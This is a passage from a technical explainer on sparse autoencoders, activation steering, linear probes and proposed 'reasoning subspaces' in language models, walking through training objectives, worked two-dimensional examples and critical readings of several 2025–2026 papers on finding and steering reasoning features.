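# Sparse autoencoders and activation steering for monitoring and guiding reasoning in language models

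## What are sparse autoencoders, activation steering and reasoning subspaces?

Sparse autoencoders and activation steering are two ways of working with the internal state of a language model, the kind of program behind systems such as ChatGPT. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits that state into parts that a person or another program can read. Activation steering changes the state while the model generates text, to change what it writes. Researchers built both methods for language models in general and have since applied them to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A reasoning subspace is a conjectured set of directions in the model's internal state that carries information about its reasoning. Researchers don't yet know whether one exists in a small and separable form. If it does, a monitor could read that information in one place, and a steering method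 could change it there.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

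*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave what is now the usual picture of a transformer. A running vector, the residual stream, passes up through the model, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and an addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The methods below are plausible because the model itself builds activations by adding vectors. It therefore makes sense to ask which vectors went into the sum, and adding one more from outside is the same kind of operation that the layers perform. Researchers look for directions rather than single coordinates because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get the same model.

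Information also moves between tokens, but only forwards. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bar" in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" must be the same in both sentences, because the words that would settle its meaning come later. The same limit applies to a monitor that reads activations in the middle of a chain of thought. Those activations may include some anticipation of the next step, but the model can only have computed them from the text so far.

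A model's written reasoning is both output and input, since later tokens can draw on every token the model has already written. Changing the activations at one token can therefore alter the next word and, through that word, everything after it.

### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and two kinds matter for reasoning.

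Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning trains a model to imitate examples. Each example contains a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the exact tokens of the reasoning and answer, given the question. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the objective as the average of log π(z\*, y\* | x), where x is the question, z\* the expert's reasoning, y\* the answer, and π the model's probability. The procedure is called distillation when the reasoning comes from another model.

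Reinforcement learning on checked answers supplies no reasoning to copy. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best-known public account comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a base model this way with no fine-tuning beforehand. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags. The algorithm then scored each attempt against its own group:

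A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the correctness rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Based on these rewards alone, each correct attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes each correct attempt as a whole more likely and each wrong one less likely. No part of the reward depends on whether the steps are valid, so a sound argument and a flawed one that happens to reach the same right answer count the same.

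The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its chains of thought grew longer throughout training, and at one point its use of the word "wait" during reflections rose suddenly. A feature that is active at "wait" is hard to interpret because it might track the act of reconsidering or only the word.

In practice, developers combine the two kinds of training. DeepSeek's released model, R1, was fine-tuned on a few thousand curated examples, then trained with reinforcement learning, then put through another round of each. DeepSeek also distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) relays the finding that these did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. Much interpretability work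 uses such distilled models, which are small enough to study. They learned their reasoning style by imitation, so results on them may not carry over to a model that developed its own style through reinforcement learning.

The Allen Institute for AI released the cleanest material for comparing the training stages with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The release includes a base model; a "Think" model made by fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning, in that order; and an "RL-Zero" model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It also includes the intermediate checkpoints and the data. Even this base model was trained on some reasoning, because the developers deliberately put thinking traces into the last part of its training. DeepSeek's base model was trained on web pages that contained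 many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because single neurons respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so long as only a few of them are active at once. Older methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, can't return more directions than there are dimensions. An SAE instead learns a dictionary of many more directions than the activation has dimensions, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them.

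Call the activation x, the dictionary directions f₁ to fₘ, and their strengths z₁ to zₘ. The encoder computes the strengths:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a learned matrix, b a learned vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

x̂ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ + c

with c another learned vector. A feature is one direction fᵢ together with its strength zᵢ. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small over many millions of activations.

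With a large dictionary and no further constraint this would be easy and useless, since countless combinations rebuild any given activation. Something has to force most strengths to zero. The older way is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the strengths to the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to sparsity relative to accuracy. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active features, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of their strengths instead. A network could lower this sum without changing what it represents by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller. Holding every direction to length one prevents this, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) achieves the same effect by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the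 length of its direction.

The L1 penalty makes active features systematically too weak. For a single active feature with true strength a and estimated strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which applies SAEs to reasoning, describes this bias as suppressing the features' magnitudes. That paper concentrates on the other method, Top-K, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Because the researcher chooses the number of active features directly, the loss needs no penalty and consists only of the reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that Top-K gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than the plain ReLU version, by a margin that grew with the size of the SAE.

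A two-dimensional example shows what all this does. Let the dictionary hold three directions, each of length one:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), f₃ = (0, 1)

and let the activation be x = (1.6, 0.8). Three directions in two dimensions is one too many, so x has more than one exact description. It equals f₁ + f₂, with strengths that sum to 2.0. It also equals 1.6f₁ + 0.8f₃, with strengths that sum to 2.4. Blends of the two work as well and fall in between. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so the L1 penalty decides, and it favours f₁ + f₂. Top-K with k = 2 has no opinion about this activation, because both descriptions use two features; what the SAE learned from all its other activations has to break the tie.

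f₁ + f₂ is the right answer only if the model really built the activation that way. Sparsity is an assumption about how models represent things, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that under enough optimisation pressure it stops being a good proxy for what a person can interpret. They also note that the approach assumes concepts correspond to directions, which appears to hold for many concepts but, in some models, fails for others.

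The example also shows why the encoder and the decoder need different directions. The simplest detector for f₁ would take the first coordinate of x. Because the two directions overlap, it would return 1.6 where the correct strength is 1, and 0.6 for an activation that contains only f₂. A better detector subtracts 0.75 times the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for our x and 0 for f₂ alone. The encoder's weights for the feature, (1, −0.75), therefore differ in direction from the feature itself, (1, 0). Jørgensen and Hansen explain that the encoder detects features and the decoder represents them, so a researcher who wants the direction of a concept should take it from the decoder.

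SAE features come without labels, so researchers usually label each one by collecting the passages where it is most active and looking for what they have in common. The resulting label is a hypothesis that still needs testing. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. By the same logic, an SAE trained on few long chains of thought may have no feature for a behavior such as backtracking (abandoning a step and returning to an earlier one), even if the model backtracks often.

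### Steering an activation

Steering in its basic form is one line:

x′ = x + αv

The researcher adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at a chosen layer for some or all tokens, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. A negative α steers the model in the opposite direction.

The vector can be an SAE direction. With v = f₂ and α = 2 in the example above, steering changes the activation from (1.6, 0.8) to (2.8, 2.4). Subtracting f₂ at its original strength of 1 instead leaves (1, 0), which is f₁. The effect of an edit depends on how the SAE decomposes the activation. If the SAE had used the other description, 1.6f₁ + 0.8f₃, there would have been no f₂ to remove, and removing f₃ would have left (1.6, 0).

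A more common source needs no SAE. Collect activations from text that shows the behaviour, collect others from text that does not, and subtract the averages:

v = (average x with the behaviour) − (average x without it)

If activations at backtracking sentences averaged (1.9, 1.2) and those at other sentences (1.3, 0.4), the steering vector v would be (0.6, 0.8), which is f₂ again. Real data rarely gives such a clean result, because anything else that differs between the two sets of text, such as topic, position in the answer or word choice, also ends up in v. The subtraction doesn't show which part of v changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can also train v directly, adjusting it until the model's output changes as desired.

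Adding a direction pushes every token by the same amount. Clamping, the usual alternative with SAEs, sets a feature to the same final strength everywhere. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, one encodes the activation, overwrites the chosen strength zᵢ with a fixed value a, decodes, and then adds back the part of the original that the SAE had failed to reconstruct (that leftover becomes a problem of its own for monitoring). Because the decoder is only a sum, the steps collapse to

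x′ = x + (a − zᵢ)fᵢ

Clamping f₂ at 3 adds 2f₂ at a token where the feature's activation was 1, and 3f₂ where it was 0. Adding 2f₂ everywhere would instead have brought those activations to 3 and 2. Clamping at zero removes the feature wherever the encoder finds it. The right strength has to be found by trial. Jørgensen and Hansen searched values from 100 to 575 on Google's Gemma 2 and picked one for each feature, since they did not expect a single value to suit them all.

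Many researchers use "removing a direction" to mean removing everything that lies along it, whichever features contributed it, and papers do not always distinguish this from subtracting a single feature's contribution. In the example, x has a component of 1.6 along f₂, of which 0.6 comes from f₁ because the two features overlap. Projecting out the direction gives (0.64, −0.48), whereas subtracting only f₂'s own contribution gives (1, 0). The two operations agree only when the features are at right angles to one another, and they cannot all be at right angles when there are more features than dimensions.

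### Linear probes

A linear probe starts from the other end. An SAE finds directions first and leaves the naming for later, whereas a probe begins with a concept that the researcher has already chosen. The researcher labels a set of activations (this step is correct, that one is not) and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes close to 1 for one label and 0 for the other. That is ordinary logistic regression, a method far older than language models. It is cheap, it needs labels, and it returns one direction for the one thing someone thought to ask about. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a large set of probes whose labels nobody knows yet, which is a fair way to see how close the two are.

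An activation monitor is any detector, such as a probe or a set of SAE features, that reads activations instead of the text an ordinary monitor would read.

### Reasoning subspaces, and three different claims

A single direction may not be enough to represent something as varied as reasoning. A subspace generalises the idea to k directions at right angles to one another, and contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding them. Any activation then splits into a part inside the subspace and a remainder. A researcher can remove the part inside the subspace, or keep only that part, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

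Much of the confusion in this literature comes from conflating three claims about a direction or subspace. The weakest is that it correlates with reasoning, so a probe can read from it whether the model is, say, checking an earlier step. The next is that changing it changes the output. The strongest is that the model uses it to reason. Neither of the stronger claims follows from the one before it. A probe can detect information that no later layer uses. Almost any sufficiently large change to the activations changes the output, so an effect on the output is weak evidence that the model reasons with that direction or subspace. For example, a vector that makes "wait" more likely will lengthen a chain of thought but may not change how the model reaches its answer.

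In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote out 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and modular arithmetic, in six forms that included English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation. They ran the texts through five base models of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on activations from one form identified the concept in another form up to 60% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. This is a correlation, and a fairly modest one, since the surface form affected the activations much more strongly than the concept did in all five models. Yuan and Su then averaged the activations for each concept and extracted a 10-dimensional subspace that separates the concepts.

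To test causation, they took the activation from one form and inserted it while the model processed another. Swapping the whole activation preserved 44–56% of the model's top predictions, while swapping only the ten dimensions preserved 90–96%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because swapping ten dimensions that did nothing would preserve every prediction. They also found that deleting the ten dimensions disrupts the output in a targeted way, which is more direct evidence that the model depends on them. But each text already contained its conclusion, so the models had no inference left to make, and the subspace may well encode which kind of reasoning a passage is about.

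*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) comes closer to the strongest claim. The researchers had models judge one-step arguments ("If the desk is cool, then it is pink. The desk is pink. Therefore, the desk is cool.") and answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. At each layer, they searched for the smallest subspace that would preserve the model's answers when they replaced everything outside it with an average taken from neutral text. Two dimensions out of 4,096 were enough in the middle of Qwen3-8B, and one was enough in the middle of Gemma-4-12B. Keeping only those dimensions left accuracy on the arguments at 0.99, averaged over the two models, but severely reduced performance on factual questions, word recall and multiplication. Deleting only those dimensions lowered accuracy on the arguments from 0.99 to 0.51, which is chance level, and barely affected the other tasks. The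 result held for arguments made of nonsense words.

This subspace is decodable, sufficient and selectively necessary, and few reasoning directions have passed as many tests, but it is still unclear what it represents. In the last layer tested in Qwen, the recovered subspace only controlled whether the model answered "1" or "2". Deleting it took a multiple-choice knowledge test from good scores to 0% when the options were 1 and 2, and did no harm when they were A and B. The middle-layer subspace must do something else, because deleting it spared other tasks with the same 1/2 answers. It could still encode only the result of the reasoning, since a single number for "valid" or "invalid", computed by earlier layers in a much more distributed way, would pass every one of these tests. The required number of dimensions shrinks with depth in both models, which fits this interpretation. However, Gemma's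 activations also cluster by type of argument when the researchers look at two dimensions, which would not happen if the subspace encoded only validity.

Kean and Boix-Adsera also switched off the models' thinking mode and studied one inference at a time. Their two-dimensional result for a single syllogism therefore does not show that a long chain of thought, with its planning, checking and backtracking, is also two-dimensional. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) claims that activations collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces as reasoning unfolds. But a surface can be curved, so it need not be a subspace, and the fact that activations stay on it does not show that the directions along it produce the reasoning.

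### Monitoring and guiding

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a system and modifying it as separate goals. For monitoring, a direction only has to correlate with the behavior of interest, even if it has no causal effect on it. The correlation must hold in the cases where someone will rely on it, including cases unlike those used to build the monitor. Guiding requires a direction with a fairly specific causal effect, because steering that increases backtracking but also worsens arithmetic isn't useful.

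The best direction for detecting a feature can be the wrong direction for steering. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if f₃ never occurs in the training text and f₁ comes and goes at random, a probe for f₂ should ignore the first coordinate, which f₁ disturbs, and read the second. Its weight vector then points along (0, 1) and detects f₂ perfectly. But this is the direction of f₃, so using it to steer the model towards f₂ adds f₃ instead.

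Errors in monitoring and steering also have different consequences. A monitor's false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, and a miss leaves the model unchanged. A bad steering vector changes the text the model writes, and the model bases its later reasoning on that text.

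## How are features linked to reasoning found?

A trained SAE can have tens of thousands of unlabelled features. Nobody can read the passages that most activate each one, so researchers use a rule to pick a few candidates to examine. This rule determines in advance what will count as a reasoning feature.

The crudest method is to pick the features that are most active while a model reasons. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, a small exploratory project, tried this on 32 solutions that a distilled DeepSeek model wrote to school maths problems. One feature ranked near the top in 28 solutions and responded to words typical of the model's thinking, but another ranked near the top in all 32 and responded to tokens with no obvious connection. High activity in reasoning text is weak evidence that a feature is linked to reasoning, because the feature may be just as active in other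 text.

### Contrastive selection

The usual remedy is contrastive selection, which compares each feature's activity in two sets of text. In its simplest form, with R a set of activations from reasoning and N a set from other text, the score of feature i is

sᵢ = (average zᵢ over R) − (average zᵢ over N)

and the researcher keeps the features with the highest scores. This is the same subtraction that produces a steering vector, applied to the strengths of features instead of the raw activation, and it has the same weakness. If R consists of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought and N of web pages, features for algebra, for the first person and for chatty English will all score well. A high score establishes that a feature's activity goes along with something that differs between the two sets. It doesn't establish which difference that is, or that the model uses the feature for anything.

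Chance is also a problem, because the best of 65,536 features will look good on a small sample even if none is relevant. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a stricter rule. The researchers collected passages for five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking. A feature's score for backtracking was its rate of activity on backtracking passages minus its highest rate on any other kind or on ordinary text, so a feature for reasoning in general would fail. Candidates then had to pass again on separate data, and the researchers fixed the features and their detection thresholds before the final test.

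### From ten words to 46 features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, built their contrast from individual words. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from R1, and trained an SAE with 65,536 features on its layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from ordinary chat and half from R1's reasoning about maths, science, code and puzzles. About 86 features are active on a typical token. The reconstruction explains 68.5% of the variance in the activations according to the preprint, and 84.2% at almost the same sparsity according to the conference version (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026). If the lower figure is right, methods that use only these features miss nearly a third of the variance.

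To choose the words, they compared how often each word occurs in R1's reasoning with how often it occurs in reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words with the largest increase, dropped those that are common in books, and picked the final ten by hand with the help of research on how people talk through problems:

*alternatively, hmm, maybe, wait, perhaps, let me, therefore, however, but, another*

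They kept "but" even though it is too common in books to pass the filter. Using the same problems on both sides was a good choice because it controls for topic, leaving the difference between thinking aloud and presenting a finished solution.

They hypothesized that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model. To test this, they prevented the model from writing them. Accuracy fell from 53.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2024, from 93.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and from 50.0% to 41.9% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Banning ten random words instead gave accuracies of 48.6%, 89.4% and 48.5%. The words therefore matter to the model's success, most clearly on AIME. This is unsurprising because the model reads its own output, and if it can't write "wait" it may have no practised way of starting a second attempt. The test provides little evidence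 about the features that are active near the word.

The selection itself uses a score called ReasonScore. For every occurrence of a listed word in 10 million tokens of reasoning, take a window from two tokens before it to three tokens after. Let aᵢ be feature i's share of all feature activity inside these windows, and bᵢ its share everywhere else. Then

ReasonScoreᵢ = aᵢ · Hᵢ^0.7 − bᵢ

The factor Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. If pᵢ(r) is the fraction of it that falls near word r,

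Hᵢ = −(1 / log 10) · Σ pᵢ(r) log pᵢ(r)

which is 1 for a feature equally active near all ten words, 0.30 for one split equally between two, and 0 for one that is active near a single word.

A feature that accounts for 0.2% of the activity inside the windows and 0.05% outside scores 0.15% if it covers all ten words evenly, about 0.04% if it covers two, and −0.05% if it covers only one. A pure detector for "wait" therefore cannot be selected. But a detector for hesitant wording in general and a feature for the act of reconsidering would both get the best possible score, so the formula cannot distinguish them. The falsification tests in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) address this confusion. A feature for reconsidering also loses points whenever the model reconsiders without using one of the ten words, because that activity counts towards bᵢ.

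The formula also favours features that are active everywhere. A feature that accounts for 1% of the activity inside the windows and 0.8% outside can score 0.2%, more than the feature in the example, even though that one is four times as active near the listed words as elsewhere.

Galichin and colleagues selected the 200 highest-scoring features, or the top 0.3%. This cut-off would return 200 features even if none concerned reasoning. The scores have no natural break at that point, and the researchers chose a number they could inspect by hand. They kept a feature if the relevant concept was reliably present when the feature was active, the feature was active across varied reasoning tasks, and it raised or lowered the probability of words that made sense for reasoning. This left 46 features, which they describe as tracking uncertainty, exploration or reflection. That count would be more informative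 alongside the number of features that pass the same inspection in a random sample of 200.

They also had GPT-4o label the 46 features by describing how the model's output changed when they pushed each feature up or down. The two sets of labels don't match well. Feature 61104 tracks uncertainty according to the manual reading, but GPT-4o put it in a group for conceptual depth and elaboration. Feature 46691 was manually labeled as reflection, but GPT-4o labeled it as the handling of edge cases. The manual labels describe where a feature is active, while GPT-4o's describe what its direction does to the output, and these can differ.

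### Steering with the selected features

To steer the model, Galichin and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations throughout generation, at twice the feature's highest observed strength. They first tested all 46 features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 left it unchanged or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested the nine best, plus one that shortened the reasoning, on three benchmarks, using a majority vote over four attempts. The paper reports results for seven of these ten, including those below. Each cell gives accuracy and average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

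| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Six of the seven features beat the unsteered model on all three benchmarks. The abstract reports 2.2% better performance with 20.5% longer reasoning, but these two numbers belong to different features. Feature 4395 gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 with reasoning about 5% longer, while feature 16778 gained 0.8 points with reasoning 20.5% longer. The largest gain came from feature 61104, which made the reasoning slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't fully explain why steering helped.

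The gains are fragile. AIME has 30 questions, so 13.4 points is four questions. The nine features were chosen from 46 for their performance on MATH-500, so part of their advantage there is luck, and the MATH-500 results are the least informative. The table has no row for random features to compare against. The unsteered figures are also identical to those in the word-ban experiment, where the paper calls them single-attempt accuracy instead of a majority vote, so one label is probably wrong. If the steering baseline is a single attempt, voting alone could account for some of the improvement.

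### Before and after reasoning fine-tuning

Galichin and colleagues also claim that these features appear only after a model has learned to reason. To test this, they trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, reading ordinary web text, and then continued training that SAE after swapping in the reasoning model, the reasoning text or both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

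| What the SAE was last trained on | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Both, with reasoning text introduced first | 60% |
| Both, with the reasoning model introduced first | 51% |

The zero in the second row is probably due to the SAE's training text. When a reasoning model processes only web pages, its activations give an SAE little opportunity to learn features for reasoning.

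The comparison between 4% and 60% matters most because the text is the same and only the model has changed. It suggests that fine-tuning created the features, but other explanations remain. As the researchers acknowledge, fine-tuning may have rotated an existing direction far enough to fall below 0.7. The SAEs in the last two rows also had two rounds of further training, while the one in the third row had only one, so they had more time to move away from the original dictionary. Even in the final condition, where all 46 features should exist, the test misses at least 40% of them, so failing to find a feature in the base model is weak evidence that it is absent.

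Some of the features have counterparts in other layers and in another model family. The researchers trained SAEs on five other layers and looked for features active on the same tokens. In layer 21, 59% of the 200 selected features had a close match, compared with 41% of random features. In layer 13, the figures were 33.5% and 15%. The researchers also found features with similar activity in a reasoning model from the Nemotron family.

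### Adding the labels afterwards

A word list restricts the search to behaviours that have telltale words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, tried to do without one. Their method, RISE, trains an SAE on one activation per sentence-level step of reasoning and uses labels only afterwards, to find out what the SAE has learned. They collected responses to 500 problems from the MATH dataset from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, split the responses into steps, and recorded the activation at the delimiter token that ends each step. Their SAE has only 2,048 features, on the grounds that reasoning behaviours are much simpler than language as a whole. The paper includes a proof that such an SAE recovers the true directions behind the activations if each activation is a sparse sum of sufficiently distinct directions, but that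 assumption needs evidence.

GPT-5 then sorted the steps into reflection (re-examining an earlier step), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and everything else. The researchers found the most active features for each group and marked them on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions close together. Features for reflection and backtracking formed tight clusters, while the rest were scattered. The researchers measured the separation with silhouette scores, which compare how close points lie to their own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. Separation was generally greater in later layers. It was strong between either behaviour and "everything else" but modest between reflection and backtracking, so the geometry is better evidence of a distinction between reconsidering and carrying on than of two separate behaviours. The paper rescales the scores across layers, so they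 show where separation peaks but not how large it is.

To test for a causal effect, Zhang and colleagues discarded features that were active for several behaviours, averaged the remaining reflection features into one vector w, and changed the activation h at the end of each step:

h′ = h + αw(w·h)

If w has length one, α = −1 removes the component along the direction and α = 1 doubles it. On the 2025 AIME, the average number of reflection steps was 90.5 without steering. It fell to 73.6 at α = −1 and 58.6 at α = −1.5, and rose to 131.0 at α = 1 and 166.9 at α = 1.5. (The paper's general formula has a minus sign, which would reverse the order of these results, but its worked example uses a plus sign for amplification.) The vectors also worked outside mathematics, on the logic benchmark KnowLogic, where amplifying reflection raised the number of reflection steps from 35.6 to 51.0 and suppressing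 it lowered the number to 26.0.

The effect is clear and graded, but probably shallower than it looks. The researchers took the vector from the final layer and applied it there. A standard transformer uses the final layer's output only to predict the next token, so the edit can directly change only the first token of the next step. Any other change follows from that token, so a vector that only makes steps start with "Wait" more often could produce the same counts.

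RISE also tries to find a behaviour that nobody had labelled. The researchers gave every direction a weight and adjusted the weights until adding the weighted sum made the model's next-token probabilities as concentrated as possible. This method selects directions by their effect on the output words rather than by contrasting texts. The highest-weighted directions lay close together on the map and partly overlapped with those for reflection and backtracking. Injecting them cut reflection steps on AIME from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question. Steps began less often with "Wait" and more often with numbers. Zhang and colleagues call this a confidence vector and present it as a discovery beyond human supervision. The SAE learned the directions without labels, but the researchers chose to look for confidence.

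### Tokens, sentences and whole turns

Galichin's SAE encodes single tokens, while RISE encodes sentences. This choice limits what a feature can represent, regardless of how features are later selected. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs trained on single tokens often recover only concepts that are noisy, very local or specific to one token. Single-token SAEs also produce a lot of output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of preliminary results, notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice.

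In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trained an ordinary SAE on the averages. Averaging largely cancels out details that vary from token to token and keeps whatever persists through the turn. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a million chat conversations, with about 128 active features per input. For a turn of 1,000 tokens, that leaves about 128 numbers to read instead of 128,000.

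In the best example from Der and colleagues, a user asks for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the assistant answers 95. The most active features of a per-token SAE concern digits and arithmetic. One of the most active features of the turn-averaged SAE is automatically labelled as incorrect answers to digit-exclusion puzzles, which would be far more useful for monitoring. But they picked the example by hand, and models often get such puzzles wrong, so a feature for the type of puzzle could have received the same label. Running the SAE on the same exchange with the correct answer, 88, would help show whether the feature responds to the error or to the type of puzzle.

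On 2,000 held-out turns, Claude judged that the turn-averaged SAE's features described the turn more completely than the strongest features of the per-token SAE in 79.7% of comparisons. When Claude instead used the features to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the per-token features and 73.9% with the turn-averaged ones, because rare words identify a text well. The preference for turn-averaged features in the first test depends on the judge. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, one version of Claude chose at chance level while another still preferred the turn-averaged features.

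Der and colleagues tested averaging on chat, but long chains of thought are a harder case. The model that Galichin and colleagues studied wrote 12,400 tokens on a typical AIME question. A 20-token backtrack would make up 0.16% of the tokens averaged, and the average wouldn't show where it happened. The full average also isn't available until the turn ends, which is too late for a monitor meant to intervene.

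Sentences avoid most of this, but RISE's version has its own blind spot. It reads one token per step and relies on the model having gathered the relevant information there. That token is also where the model predicts how the next step begins, so its activation can mix the step that has just ended with the one about to start. (Step-level SAEs, a related design, encode each step given the text before it.)

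Wang and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of per-token and chunk-averaged SAEs, since they trained all their SAEs on the same billion tokens and the same layer of one model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The per-token SAEs encoded single tokens, and the others encoded the average over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. They then rewrote backtracking passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The selected feature of a chunk-averaged SAE still detected 66% of these passages, while those of the two per-token SAEs detected under 5%. With the cue words left in, a per-token SAE had the best detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning. Each SAE used only one feature to detect backtracking, so a combination of per-token features might do better. The test also used a base model processing finished passages, and a reasoning model's activations could differ while it writes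 its own chain of thought.

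## Do these features track reasoning or only its wording?

Contrastive selection can't distinguish a feature for reconsidering from a detector for the word "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing the wording while keeping the reasoning fixed, and vice versa.

They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria. Reasoning specificity requires the feature to be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. Non-spurious correlation requires it to stay inactive on text that contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider", but no actual reasoning. Semantic invariance requires its activity to stay about the same when the wording of the reasoning changes but the logic does not. Contrastive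 selection tests only for reasoning specificity, so a feature that merely detects the word "wait" can pass.

### Why a sparse code might keep only the cue

Ma and colleagues first give a mathematical reason to expect trouble. They suppose that the activation during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an expected squared length of 1, so b sets the size of the varied part. The SAE's dictionary contains all k directions, which are orthogonal. Without a sparsity penalty, the SAE would reconstruct h perfectly.

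The L1 penalty moves every strength towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue pays this cost once. The varied part pays it in each of its k − 1 directions, where it typically has a strength of only b/√(k − 1). The theorem states that the expected squared length of what survives is at most b²Ψ(u), with

Ψ(u) = 2φ(u)/u and u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

where φ is the standard normal density. The number u is how many standard deviations a strength must reach to survive at all. With λ/b = 0.4, it equals 0.2√(k − 1), and the share of the varied part that the SAE can recover falls very quickly:

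| Dimensions of the varied part (k − 1) | u | Upper bound on the share recovered | Exact expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

The last column uses the exact expression from the proof, which the theorem replaces with a simpler, looser bound. A cue as strong as the whole varied part (a = b) is reduced to 0.8b in every row, so it keeps 64% of its squared length.

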